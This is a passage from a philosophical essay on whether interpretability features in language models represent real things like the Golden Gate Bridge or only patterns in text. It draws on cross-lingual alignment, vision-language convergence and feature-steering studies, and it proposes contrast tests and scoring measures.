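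A copy of a text is also a perfect translation of it, even if nobody tells the model which sentences correspond. To test how much this helps, Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, trained a very small BERT on the New Testament and a copy of it, then scored how well its vectors matched words and sentences across the two. The model scored 0.70 out of 1. When one half of the Bible text was in English and the other half in the copy, so that no sentence appeared in both, the score fell to 0.25, which means the alignment was much weaker but still present.

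When Dufter and Schütze reversed the words of every sentence in the copy, the score fell to 0.01, even though a reversed sentence describes the same events and keeps the same neighbouring words. They suspect that the model couldn't match positions, because the first word in one language corresponded to the last in the other. Reversing real German text also lowered accuracy, from 57 to 41 percent, on the task that K and colleagues used.

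So to produce the alignment, the texts have to be arranged in similar ways as well as share a subject. A defender of the view that features are about things can fairly reply that people wouldn't recognise much in reversed speech either, even though ordinary speech can be about bridges.

### When identical statistics aren't enough

Unlike BERT, models that predict the next token often fail to align a language with its own copy.

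Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, trained a small model on equal amounts of English and a copy of English. It predicted each version worse than a model that had seen only half as much text, all in one language. The vectors for matching words were no closer than chance, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Making one version nine times as common as the other raised this to 0.28. It isn't clear that imbalance has the same effect on real languages.

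Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, found that one model trained on eight copies needed five times as many training steps to reach the same prediction error as a model trained on one copy. When matching tokens started training with identical vectors, this difference disappeared. So a solution shared across the copies exists, but training doesn't usually find it.

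Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, looked at facts. They invented 2,048 of them, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and controlled how often each appeared in each copy of English. Their measure is

$$100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy gained per exposure in the other copy}}{\text{accuracy gained per exposure in the same copy}}$$

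so 100 means that it makes no difference in which copy the model reads a fact, and 0 means that nothing carries over. A model with 360 million parameters scored −2.6, which is 0 within the margin of error. One with 7 billion scored −1.5.

This happened because the smaller model had learned the structure of English twice without connecting the two results. The token vectors for the two copies formed clouds of similar shape, and a single linear map raised the average similarity of matching tokens from 0.012 to 0.56, measured on tokens not used to fit the map. If the model had a feature for bridges in one copy, we would expect a separate feature for bridges in the other.

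This limits what the copied-English experiments show. Identical statistics reliably produce two structures of the same shape, but they are not enough to produce a single state that responds to both. In the copied languages, sharing the most frequent 2 percent of tokens raised the score to 59.9, and mixing words from both copies in 60 percent of the documents raised it to 71.8. Real text has links like these, including numerals, names and quotations. But similar changes did very little for English and Arabic, where the score stayed below 3. Replacing each Arabic word with an English equivalent, while keeping Arabic grammar, raised it to 12.6. It is therefore still partly unexplained how the multilingual features that Anthropic found arise in much larger models.

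These failures give little support to either side. Both copies of English describe the same world, but that wasn't enough to make the model unite them. More connections within the text did help.

### The world as a common cause

The copied language has the statistics of English because researchers made it by shifting the characters of English. Nobody made Chinese that way, so any similarity in which words occur together needs another explanation. Schäfer and colleagues give the obvious one, that what people say in any language reflects the same world. English and Chinese writers both mention fog in connection with the Golden Gate Bridge because the strait is foggy. If the builders had painted the bridge grey, the word for "orange" would be rarer in both sets of texts about it.

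Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, provide good evidence that the similarity doesn't depend on training one model on several languages. Each of their models had learned a single language from separate text. Using a rotation fitted on about 4,000 translated sentences, they could find the right translation of a new sentence 89 percent of the time. They then rotated the English model's activity for one country and substituted it for the German model's activity for another. This made the first country's capital more probable in 85 percent of cases, compared with about half for random activity.

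The world can't be the whole explanation, however. Speakers of Arabic and Chinese live in the same world as speakers of English and German, but the Arabic and Chinese models matched less closely (0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1) than the English and German ones (0.82). Similarity in the languages' syntax best predicted how well two models matched. Still, 0.64 is far above the average of about 0.17 that Zhou and colleagues found for sentences that weren't translations of each other.

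Anders Søgaard extends the common-cause argument to learning reference from raw text. He argues that a model could in principle connect its words to what they refer to by matching the structure it learned from text with the structure of what is seen. This would be the same puzzle as ours with "dop" and "bridge", with pictures in place of the unknown language.

Søgaard and three colleagues tested whether the structures do match in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2023), which compared fourteen language models with fourteen vision models. For each concept, they averaged a vision model's vectors for many pictures of it and a language model's vectors for its name in many sentences. They used some of the concepts to fit a rotation from the picture vectors to the name vectors, and tested it on the rest. For the best pair of models, a correct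 name was among the nearest hundred of 79,059 words and phrases 64 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for their baselines. Larger language models matched the vision models better.

Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that language and vision models must both be modelling the world because "the only common source of bias is the world." People also influence both kinds of data by choosing what to photograph and what to write about, and they tend to photograph things they have words for. The pictures came from ImageNet, where people had sorted them under names, and averaging all the pictures under one name builds that sorting into the comparison. Some of the vision models had also learned from human labels, but one family that had not still scored about 55 percent with the best language model, so labels in training can't explain most of the match.

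The rotation also needed examples of pictures paired with their names. With as few as 297 examples, it did far better than chance, but every method Li and colleagues tried without examples failed. They think one might succeed with enough random starting points. Until one does, someone outside the two models has to match the first words to pictures, much as someone has to tell the octopus which signal goes with a coconut.

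Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the most general version of the idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in 2024. Under this hypothesis, models' representations converge on a shared model of reality as the models grow. According to Xie and Alanwar, larger vision and language models agree more about which items are close together. Huh and colleagues measured this agreement by comparing each item's nearest neighbours in a vision model and a language model.

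Two 2026 papers cited by Zhou and colleagues question how well such measurements work. Gröger and colleagues found that wider and deeper models get higher scores for overall similarity whether or not they have converged, and that only the agreement about near neighbours remained after they corrected for this. Koepke and colleagues found that the nearest-neighbour measure is also fragile when the scale of the comparison changes. Part of the apparent convergence may therefore come from the measurements.

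Gaber and colleagues raise a different objection. After they applied the correction from Gröger and colleagues, the two copies of English still had clearly similar structures, but no knowledge passed between them. So even if the convergence is real, it doesn't imply that one model will connect its different ways of representing a thing. Two models could match perfectly in which items they represent as near each other, without either having a single state for the bridge.

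### From the cause of a pattern to the content of a feature

If the world explains most of what languages have in common, is a feature that relies on this common pattern therefore about the world?

Trees across a region grow narrow rings in dry years, so boards from two distant forests can have matching rings. A sawmill machine that scans boards and groups them by their rings would put these boards together. A past drought explains why they match, and if it had come ten years later, their rings would be different. But this doesn't make the machine's states about the drought, because the ring pattern was also present every time and is all the machine ever scanned.

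The same problem arises for the bridge. Its name appears with similar words in English and Chinese because of the bridge itself, and the sceptic takes the feature to represent this pattern of co-occurrence. A proximal surrogate is usually reliable because the distant thing causes it, as a white surface usually causes the brightest region in view. Pointing out the common cause therefore gives equal support to the view that the feature represents the bridge and the view that it represents the pattern.

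The common cause can also be another text. The Arabic text that Gaber and colleagues used was machine-translated from English web pages, so which words appear together in it depends largely on what English speakers wrote. Their invented facts are an even clearer case. When they tied 99 percent of each token's vector to its counterpart in the other copy of English, text about the company Cultramive in one copy was about 99 percent as useful as text about it in the other. The experiment measured answers, not features, but the model must have had something that worked across both vocabularies. Cultramive does not exist, and the agreement came from documents that the researchers had generated.

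People who think the bridge feature is about the bridge therefore need another premise. The most promising one is that a state is about whatever explains its success across all the inputs it treats alike. The English profile explains why the feature works in English, and the Chinese profile explains why it works in Chinese. But with only these two explanations, it looks like a coincidence that one state works for both, and the bridge explains why it does. This premise improves on pointing to a common cause because it gives a reason why the more distant cause matters.

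The premise has the awkward consequences that the sawmill's machine represents a drought and that a feature's content depends on a history the invariance doesn't reveal. A feature that responds to English and its copy works in both because someone shifted the characters, while one that responds to English and Chinese may work in both because of a bridge. The two features could be equally invariant. For many real passages, we would have to show that the bridge explains the agreement better than the fact that writers copy and translate one another.

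The sceptic needs a further premise too, because being nearer doesn't by itself make the profile the content. One candidate is that a state is about the nearest thing that accounts for its responses. But this rule would make our visual experiences about patterns of light, which hardly anyone wants to accept. The sceptic could limit the rule to systems that have never interacted with the distant thing, which would exempt animals, since they eat, avoid and climb what they see. But then the sceptic has to explain how people can think about Aristotle, whom they know only from texts.

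## Tests that could tell a thing from a category of text

The Golden Gate Bridge causes most of the patterns in text about it, so ordinary passages about the bridge usually contain those patterns too. To find out which of the two a feature represents, we need inputs that have one without the other. These are easiest to find if the sceptic names a specific category, such as passages that match the usual profile of words around the bridge's name. A feature about the thing and a feature for this kind of profile should respond differently in each of the six contrasts below.

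| Contrast | First input | Second input | If the feature is about the thing | If it follows the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thing, two names | A travel guide that names the Golden Gate Bridge | A log of corroded rivets that gives only the bridge's inspection number | Strong on both | Strong, then weak |
| One name, two things | "Georgia's governor met Armenia's president" | "Georgia's president met Alabama's governor" | A feature for the US state is strong, then weak | Weaker, then stronger |
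| Use and mention | A sentence from the travel guide | A proofreader's note that quotes the sentence and discusses its commas | Strong, then weak | Strong on both |
| Described, never named | "The longest suspension span on the day Amelia Earhart disappeared" | "The longest suspension span on the day Charles Lindbergh landed in Paris" | Strong, then weak | Weak on both |
| New nickname | "The Old Harp needs paint", after a prompt that gives this nickname to the Golden Gate Bridge and "the Grey Goose" to the Bay Bridge | The same sentence, after a prompt that swaps the nicknames | Strong, then weak | The same on both |
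| Misleading passage | A brochure that seems to describe the bridge | The same brochure again, after a note that it describes a replica | Strong (a mistake), then weak | Strong on both |

A test could describe the Golden Gate Bridge as "the bridge that opened five weeks before Earhart disappeared in 1937" and a bridge in Philadelphia as "the longest suspension span when Lindbergh landed in 1927". Neither description contains "San Francisco", "fog" or "orange", so a feature that responds only to the first must depend on more than the words that usually appear near the Golden Gate Bridge's name.

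On the third position, content depends on something other than invariance, so neither set of results would settle what the feature is about. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right about names, the inspection number refers to the bridge whether or not the feature responds to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière would ask what training had rewarded. Adams and Maher would care most about the misleading brochure and whether the whole model corrects its answer after reading the note.

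### Names and their bearers

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, tested the first two contrasts on ordinary text. They collected many mentions of people, places and organisations, and checked whether a model's activity for mentions of one entity formed a cluster separate from the others. A score of 1 means perfect separation. Five language models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 when one name could refer to several things, as "Oxford" can refer to a city or a university, and between 0.66 and 0.8 when one thing had several names.

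In Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state are mixed together at the input and clearly separate by layer 8. When these models process a word, they can't use the words after it, so Sakata and colleagues gave them every sentence twice and measured the second copy. The "Georgia" sentences in the table also need to be given twice, because the words that show which Georgia is meant come after the name.

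These scores are weaker evidence about single features than they seem. Before clustering, Sakata and colleagues reduced the activity to 20 dimensions with a method that uses the entities' labels to find the directions that best separate them. The result shows that the activity contains information that distinguishes the entities, but the model may not have one direction for each. Ordinary text also doesn't separate the two readings, because passages about the country mention Armenia and passages about the state mention Alabama.

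Very different names were harder. Llama-2-7B scored only 0.5 on the basketball team Saski Baskonia, which is also known as Taugrés. But a low score doesn't show that a model's states aren't about the team. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) starts from the philosopher Gottlob Frege's example of the morning star and the evening star, which are both Venus. Someone who doesn't know this can have two separate thoughts about one planet, and a model could similarly have two features about one bridge.

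The contrast is therefore fair only if the model already treats the two names as interchangeable. A good way to arrange this is to have the model produce the second version itself, as Ohmer and colleagues did when they had GPT-3.5 translate or paraphrase questions. They then compared its answers to both versions and found that they were often inconsistent, even on simple facts. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and they measured answers rather than features, but the same precaution would work for features. We could first ask a model which bridge the inspection number belongs to, and run the contrast only if it answers correctly.

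The best result from testing one name that stands for two things comes from computer code. As we saw, a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the function name "bar" when "bar" adds numbers but not when it multiplies them. Templeton and colleagues made the test harder by having "bar" call another function to do the arithmetic. Both programs define "foo", which adds, and "goo", which multiplies, but "bar" calls "foo" in one program and "goo" in the other. The addition feature responds to "bar" only when it calls "foo".

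Since both programs contain a plus sign and a multiplication sign, a feature that depended only on the neighbouring symbols would respond about equally to both. The feature also affects the model's answers. When Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and set the feature to five times its highest natural value, the model answered 3 and described the function as returning the sum of its inputs.

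This refutes the simplest textual account of the addition feature. We can still predict the results by saying that the feature responds to any name whose chain of definitions ends in a plus sign. This description is slightly more complex, but it is still short and mentions only text. It may also be the right description for a feature about what a piece of code does.

### Mentioned words and unnamed things

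A sentence can use a word to say something about the world, or mention it to say something about the word itself. "The bridge is orange" uses "bridge", whereas "'Bridge' has six letters" mentions it. A feature for the string "bridge" should respond to both sentences. A feature for bridges should respond less to the second, though it may still respond, because someone who reads about a word's spelling will probably think of what it names.

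The proofreader's note in the table is about commas, but it quotes a whole sentence from the guide so that the words that usually appear near the bridge's name are all present. A note about spelling without the quotation wouldn't help much as a test. Its neighbouring words would differ from those in sentences about bridges, so a feature for a category of text would respond less to it, just as a feature for the bridge would.

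It isn't known whether models have features that would pass. In *Speaking of Language*, Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026) list as an open question whether the distinction between use and mention can be traced to a model's internal representations. They also describe a collection of US Supreme Court opinions in which annotators have marked the words whose meaning the judges were discussing. One opinion discusses how a statute defines "pollutant". Researchers could compare a feature's response to the word in that opinion with its response to "pollutant" in a passage about a river, after matching the surrounding vocabulary as closely as possible.

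Better evidence comes from texts that describe a thing without naming it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a short medical case and asked which one other symptom to check for. The patient is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right of the abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model's most likely answer was visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous disorder of pregnancy.

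The word "preeclampsia" doesn't appear in the prompt, but several features that respond to discussions of the disorder are active, including some that respond most strongly to the word itself. Pregnancy features contribute most to activating them, followed by blood pressure features. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its other symptoms switched off too. The model then suggested asking about decreased appetite, which is common in disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts. The model had already represented these disorders as an alternative diagnosis.

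So the model uses an unnamed diagnosis to choose its answer. This shows that these features don't represent only the word "preeclampsia", but it is weak evidence that they represent more than a category of text. The symptoms are ones that Lindsey and colleagues call "textbook", and textbooks list them alongside the disorder's name. A harder case would describe a patient with all the usual symptoms and a test result that excludes preeclampsia. If the features stayed fully active, they would be responding to the usual description rather than the diagnosis.

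Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, tested descriptions more systematically, using 200 everyday nouns and three small models. Each model read a description of an object followed by "This object is called". The model's activity at that point resembled its activity for the object's name more than chance would predict, compared with ten control names. Copying this activity into a neutral prompt also made the name more probable, and had a larger effect than copying activity from a description of a closely related object. The result held for all three models, but it was weak when only one token's activity was copied halfway through the model. Another method of reading out the name did little better than chance. Cárdenas Piepereit claims only that the activity contains information about the name and makes no claim about meaning. A description may lead to a name through text alone,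 as a crossword clue does.

### A new name for an old thing

Dretske's answer to the long disjunction depends on creatures that learn new signs of the same thing. For a model whose weights no longer change, the closest equivalent to learning a new sign is being given a nickname in the prompt. The two prompts in the table contain the same words in a different order, so a feature has to track which bridge received which nickname to pass, and can't rely on which words are present.

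Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, studied something similar in puzzles about stacking blocks. They prepared 15 sets of unrelated words to replace the names of the actions, so that "pick up" might become "attack". QwQ-32B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, solved 96 percent of the ordinary puzzles and about a third of the renamed ones.

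As the model reasoned, its activity for "attack" became more like its activity for the other words that stood for "pick up". The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. Kharlapenko and colleagues then averaged the activity for one action across the sets of names and inserted the result early in the model's reasoning on new puzzles. Accuracy rose from 33 percent to as much as 43 percent, so these states also help the model solve the puzzles.

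A model can evidently give a familiar word a new role within one text. The old meanings still interfere, since the model did worst with names that all came from one other subject, such as gardening. This is a good reason to name the bridge "the Old Harp" rather than use a random string, because a reader has to ignore harps to recognise the bridge. But the blocks don't exist, and the rules in the prompt define what "attack" does, just as a program defines what "bar" does, so these states can converge without being about any object.

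A model can't make use of every new word. In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026), new nouns whose input vectors had never been trained all produced almost the same activity, with an average similarity of about 0.999, compared with 0.728 for trained nouns. Giving the new nouns the vectors of trained ones removed the problem. A nickname made of familiar tokens also avoids it.

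Training can also add a sign without changing the rest of the model. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) created new words and trained only their input vectors, using examples of concepts such as flattery or incorrect answers. The new words could then control those concepts in the model's output. The researchers also found "machine-only synonyms", words that look unrelated to people but affect the model similarly. Two words can therefore have similar effects without naming the same thing, which is a reason to test nicknames with matched foils.

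New names are also a problem for one version of the third position. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that models sometimes invent a name for something newly created. The name can't inherit its reference from the training text, because nobody there used it for that thing. They think the simplest explanation may be that models have beliefs and intentions, at least if having beliefs and intentions means behaving in ways that beliefs and intentions explain well. The Old Harp doesn't raise this problem, because a person, not the model, gives the bridge its nickname in the prompt.

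### Misled features and invented people

A feature about the bridge can activate by mistake, so a misleading passage should sometimes activate it. The brochure in the table tests whether the feature responds less to the second copy, after the note about the replica. If it does, the note has changed how the model treats the same words. On the simple textual reading, the response should stay the same, because the profile of neighbouring words is the same in both copies.

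Lindsey and colleagues found a clear case of features that respond when they shouldn't. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous one that he didn't write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model replied that it didn't know.

Features that lead Haiku to say it can't answer are active by default. Features for familiar people and known answers suppress them. In the Karpathy case, some of these "known answer" features were weakly active although the model lacked the answer, presumably because the name was familiar. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When they activated the "known answer" features during a question about Michael Batkin, who was unfamiliar to the model, it made the same kind of mistake and named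 a seemingly random sport as the one he played.

These features can be wrong about what the model knows, rather than about what Karpathy is like. The character-counting features can also be wrong about something other than a distant object.

A useful test would check whether models also have features that distinguish real things from invented ones. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) comes close, reporting some features that respond almost exclusively to known entities and others that respond almost exclusively to unknown ones. But a known entity need not be real. Sherlock Holmes is presumably known to any large model, while most real villages are not, so a feature for familiar names would respond to Holmes but not to most villages.

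### Scoring a test

A single score for a feature's performance would hide the difference that matters here. Suppose we measure two features on eight passages, with the invented values below. The first four passages are about the Golden Gate Bridge and the last four are about something else.

| Passage | Feature P | Feature Q |
|---|---|---|
| Travel article with the English name | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| Chinese translation of the article | 8.8 | 7.5 |
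| The article with a description instead of the name | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| The article with a newly introduced nickname | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| Brochure for a full-size replica | 9.4 | 2.0 |
| The article after a note that it describes a film set | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Proofreader's note that quotes the article | 8.2 | 3.0 |
| Travel article about the Bay Bridge | 7.8 | 0.5 |

Stability across surface forms depends only on the first four passages. A simple measure is

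$$\text{stability} = \frac{\text{weakest response to a bridge passage}}{\text{strongest response to a bridge passage}}$$

which is 8.0/9.2, or 0.87, for P and 4.5/9.0, or 0.50, for Q. If we looked only at invariance, we would conclude that P is the better candidate for a feature about the bridge.

To measure discrimination, we pair every bridge passage with every other passage, which gives 16 pairs, and count how often the bridge passage gets the stronger response:

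$$\text{discrimination} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the bridge passage gets the stronger response}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

For P, the English article wins three of its four comparisons, the translation two, the description two and the nickname one. That is 8 out of 16, or 0.50, the score expected by chance. For Q, the four texts win all 16 comparisons, which gives a score of 1. P responds to anything that reads like travel writing about a famous bridge, real or invented. Q responds less evenly to the Golden Gate Bridge but separates it from the other subjects tested, so Q is the better candidate.

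Either score is easy to pass alone. A feature stuck at one value would have a stability of 1. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) found the opposite problem using pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space" meaning outer space and "space" meaning a gap between teeth. One of their scores measures how often two different meanings have different strongest features. Features that activated at random got the best possible result, because two random choices rarely match. They therefore recommend considering this score together with how often the same meaning has the same strongest feature.

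The discrimination score also depends on the comparison passages. If we replaced the last four with a recipe, a tax form, a football report and a poem about a cat, P would probably respond to none of them and score 1. This weakens much of the evidence that a feature is specific. The bridge feature could be inactive on unrelated text and still be active on the replica.

### Why the surrogate can always get richer

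Suppose the bridge feature passed all six contrasts. The simple profile of neighbouring words would then be refuted, but the sceptic could propose a better surrogate, such as passages from which a well-informed reader would conclude that the subject is the Golden Gate Bridge. Some such property always exists. A feature's strength depends only on the input, so we can write it as $g(x)$ for an input $x$ and define the set

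$$X = \{x : g(x) > t\}$$

where $t$ is the level above which we count a response as strong. Whenever the feature responds strongly, the input belongs to $X$. No choice of test passages can separate the two, because we used the feature's responses to define the set.

This makes the sceptic's position hard to refute but almost empty, because a feature can't misrepresent a category defined by the feature's own responses. The sceptic has to describe the category in some other way and say which responses are mistakes. It is fair to ask for that description before the test, since a sceptic who changes it after each failed prediction is adjusting the theory to fit the results.

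The sceptic can meet this demand for the addition feature with chains of definitions that end in a plus sign, but meeting it for the bridge feature would be much harder. To predict the response to the Earhart description, the surrogate would have to include the date of her last flight, the opening dates of several bridges and the lengths of their spans. A category that needs this much information about bridges begins to look like an indirect way of referring to a bridge.

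A more serious limit is that a feature could pass every contrast even if its subject never existed and never caused anyone to write anything. For example, a feature for Sherlock Holmes could respond to his name, to "the detective at 221B Baker Street" and to a new nickname, but ignore a different Holmes and a note about how to spell the name. A misleading story about another detective could activate it until the story revealed who the detective was. Passing therefore shows that a feature follows one subject through changes of wording and context. It doesn't show that the subject corresponds to a real thing, or that the feature would be about that thing if it did.

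The first of these difficulties applies to human perception too. What we see at a given moment depends on the light reaching our eyes and the state of our brains, so we could define a set of retinal patterns the same way as $X$. If the existence of $X$ showed that a model's features are only about text, this set would show that we see only patterns of light, which hardly anyone accepts. So the fact that every input is text or pixels is no objection to the bridge feature in particular.

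But it doesn't follow that the feature is about the bridge, because in the human case we have other reasons to favour objects. The same is true of a toad, which is fed by worms and not by patterns of light. Training on text gives us no similar reason to favour the bridge over the writing about it. If the bridge vanished but every passage stayed the same, the model's predictions would score just as well.

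Giving a model cameras and tools changes this less than we might expect. Pictures from an unattended camera or readings from a wind sensor on the bridge would be an improvement by Dretske's doorbell test, because no writer comes between the bridge and the model. A sceptic could still say that the feature is about a pattern in the pixels or the readings. And if the model's weights no longer change, events at the bridge can't affect which of its states training keeps.

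It would matter more if the model were corrected by checking its reports against the world. Suppose developers train a model to direct inspection drones. Workers strip the paint wherever the model reports a crack, and the developers reward it only for cracks that are really there. A state that tracked the usual wording of inspection reports would then lead to less reward than one that tracked the cracks. The reward still reaches the training procedure as a number, which a careless worker could get wrong, as a sceptic can point out. But a rat also learns through signals in its brain, and we don't conclude that it learns only about those signals.

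A feature trained in this way might respond to all six contrasts exactly as a feature trained on text alone does. The only reason to say that just the first feature is about the bridge would then be how the two were trained, and no comparison of their responses could reveal that.
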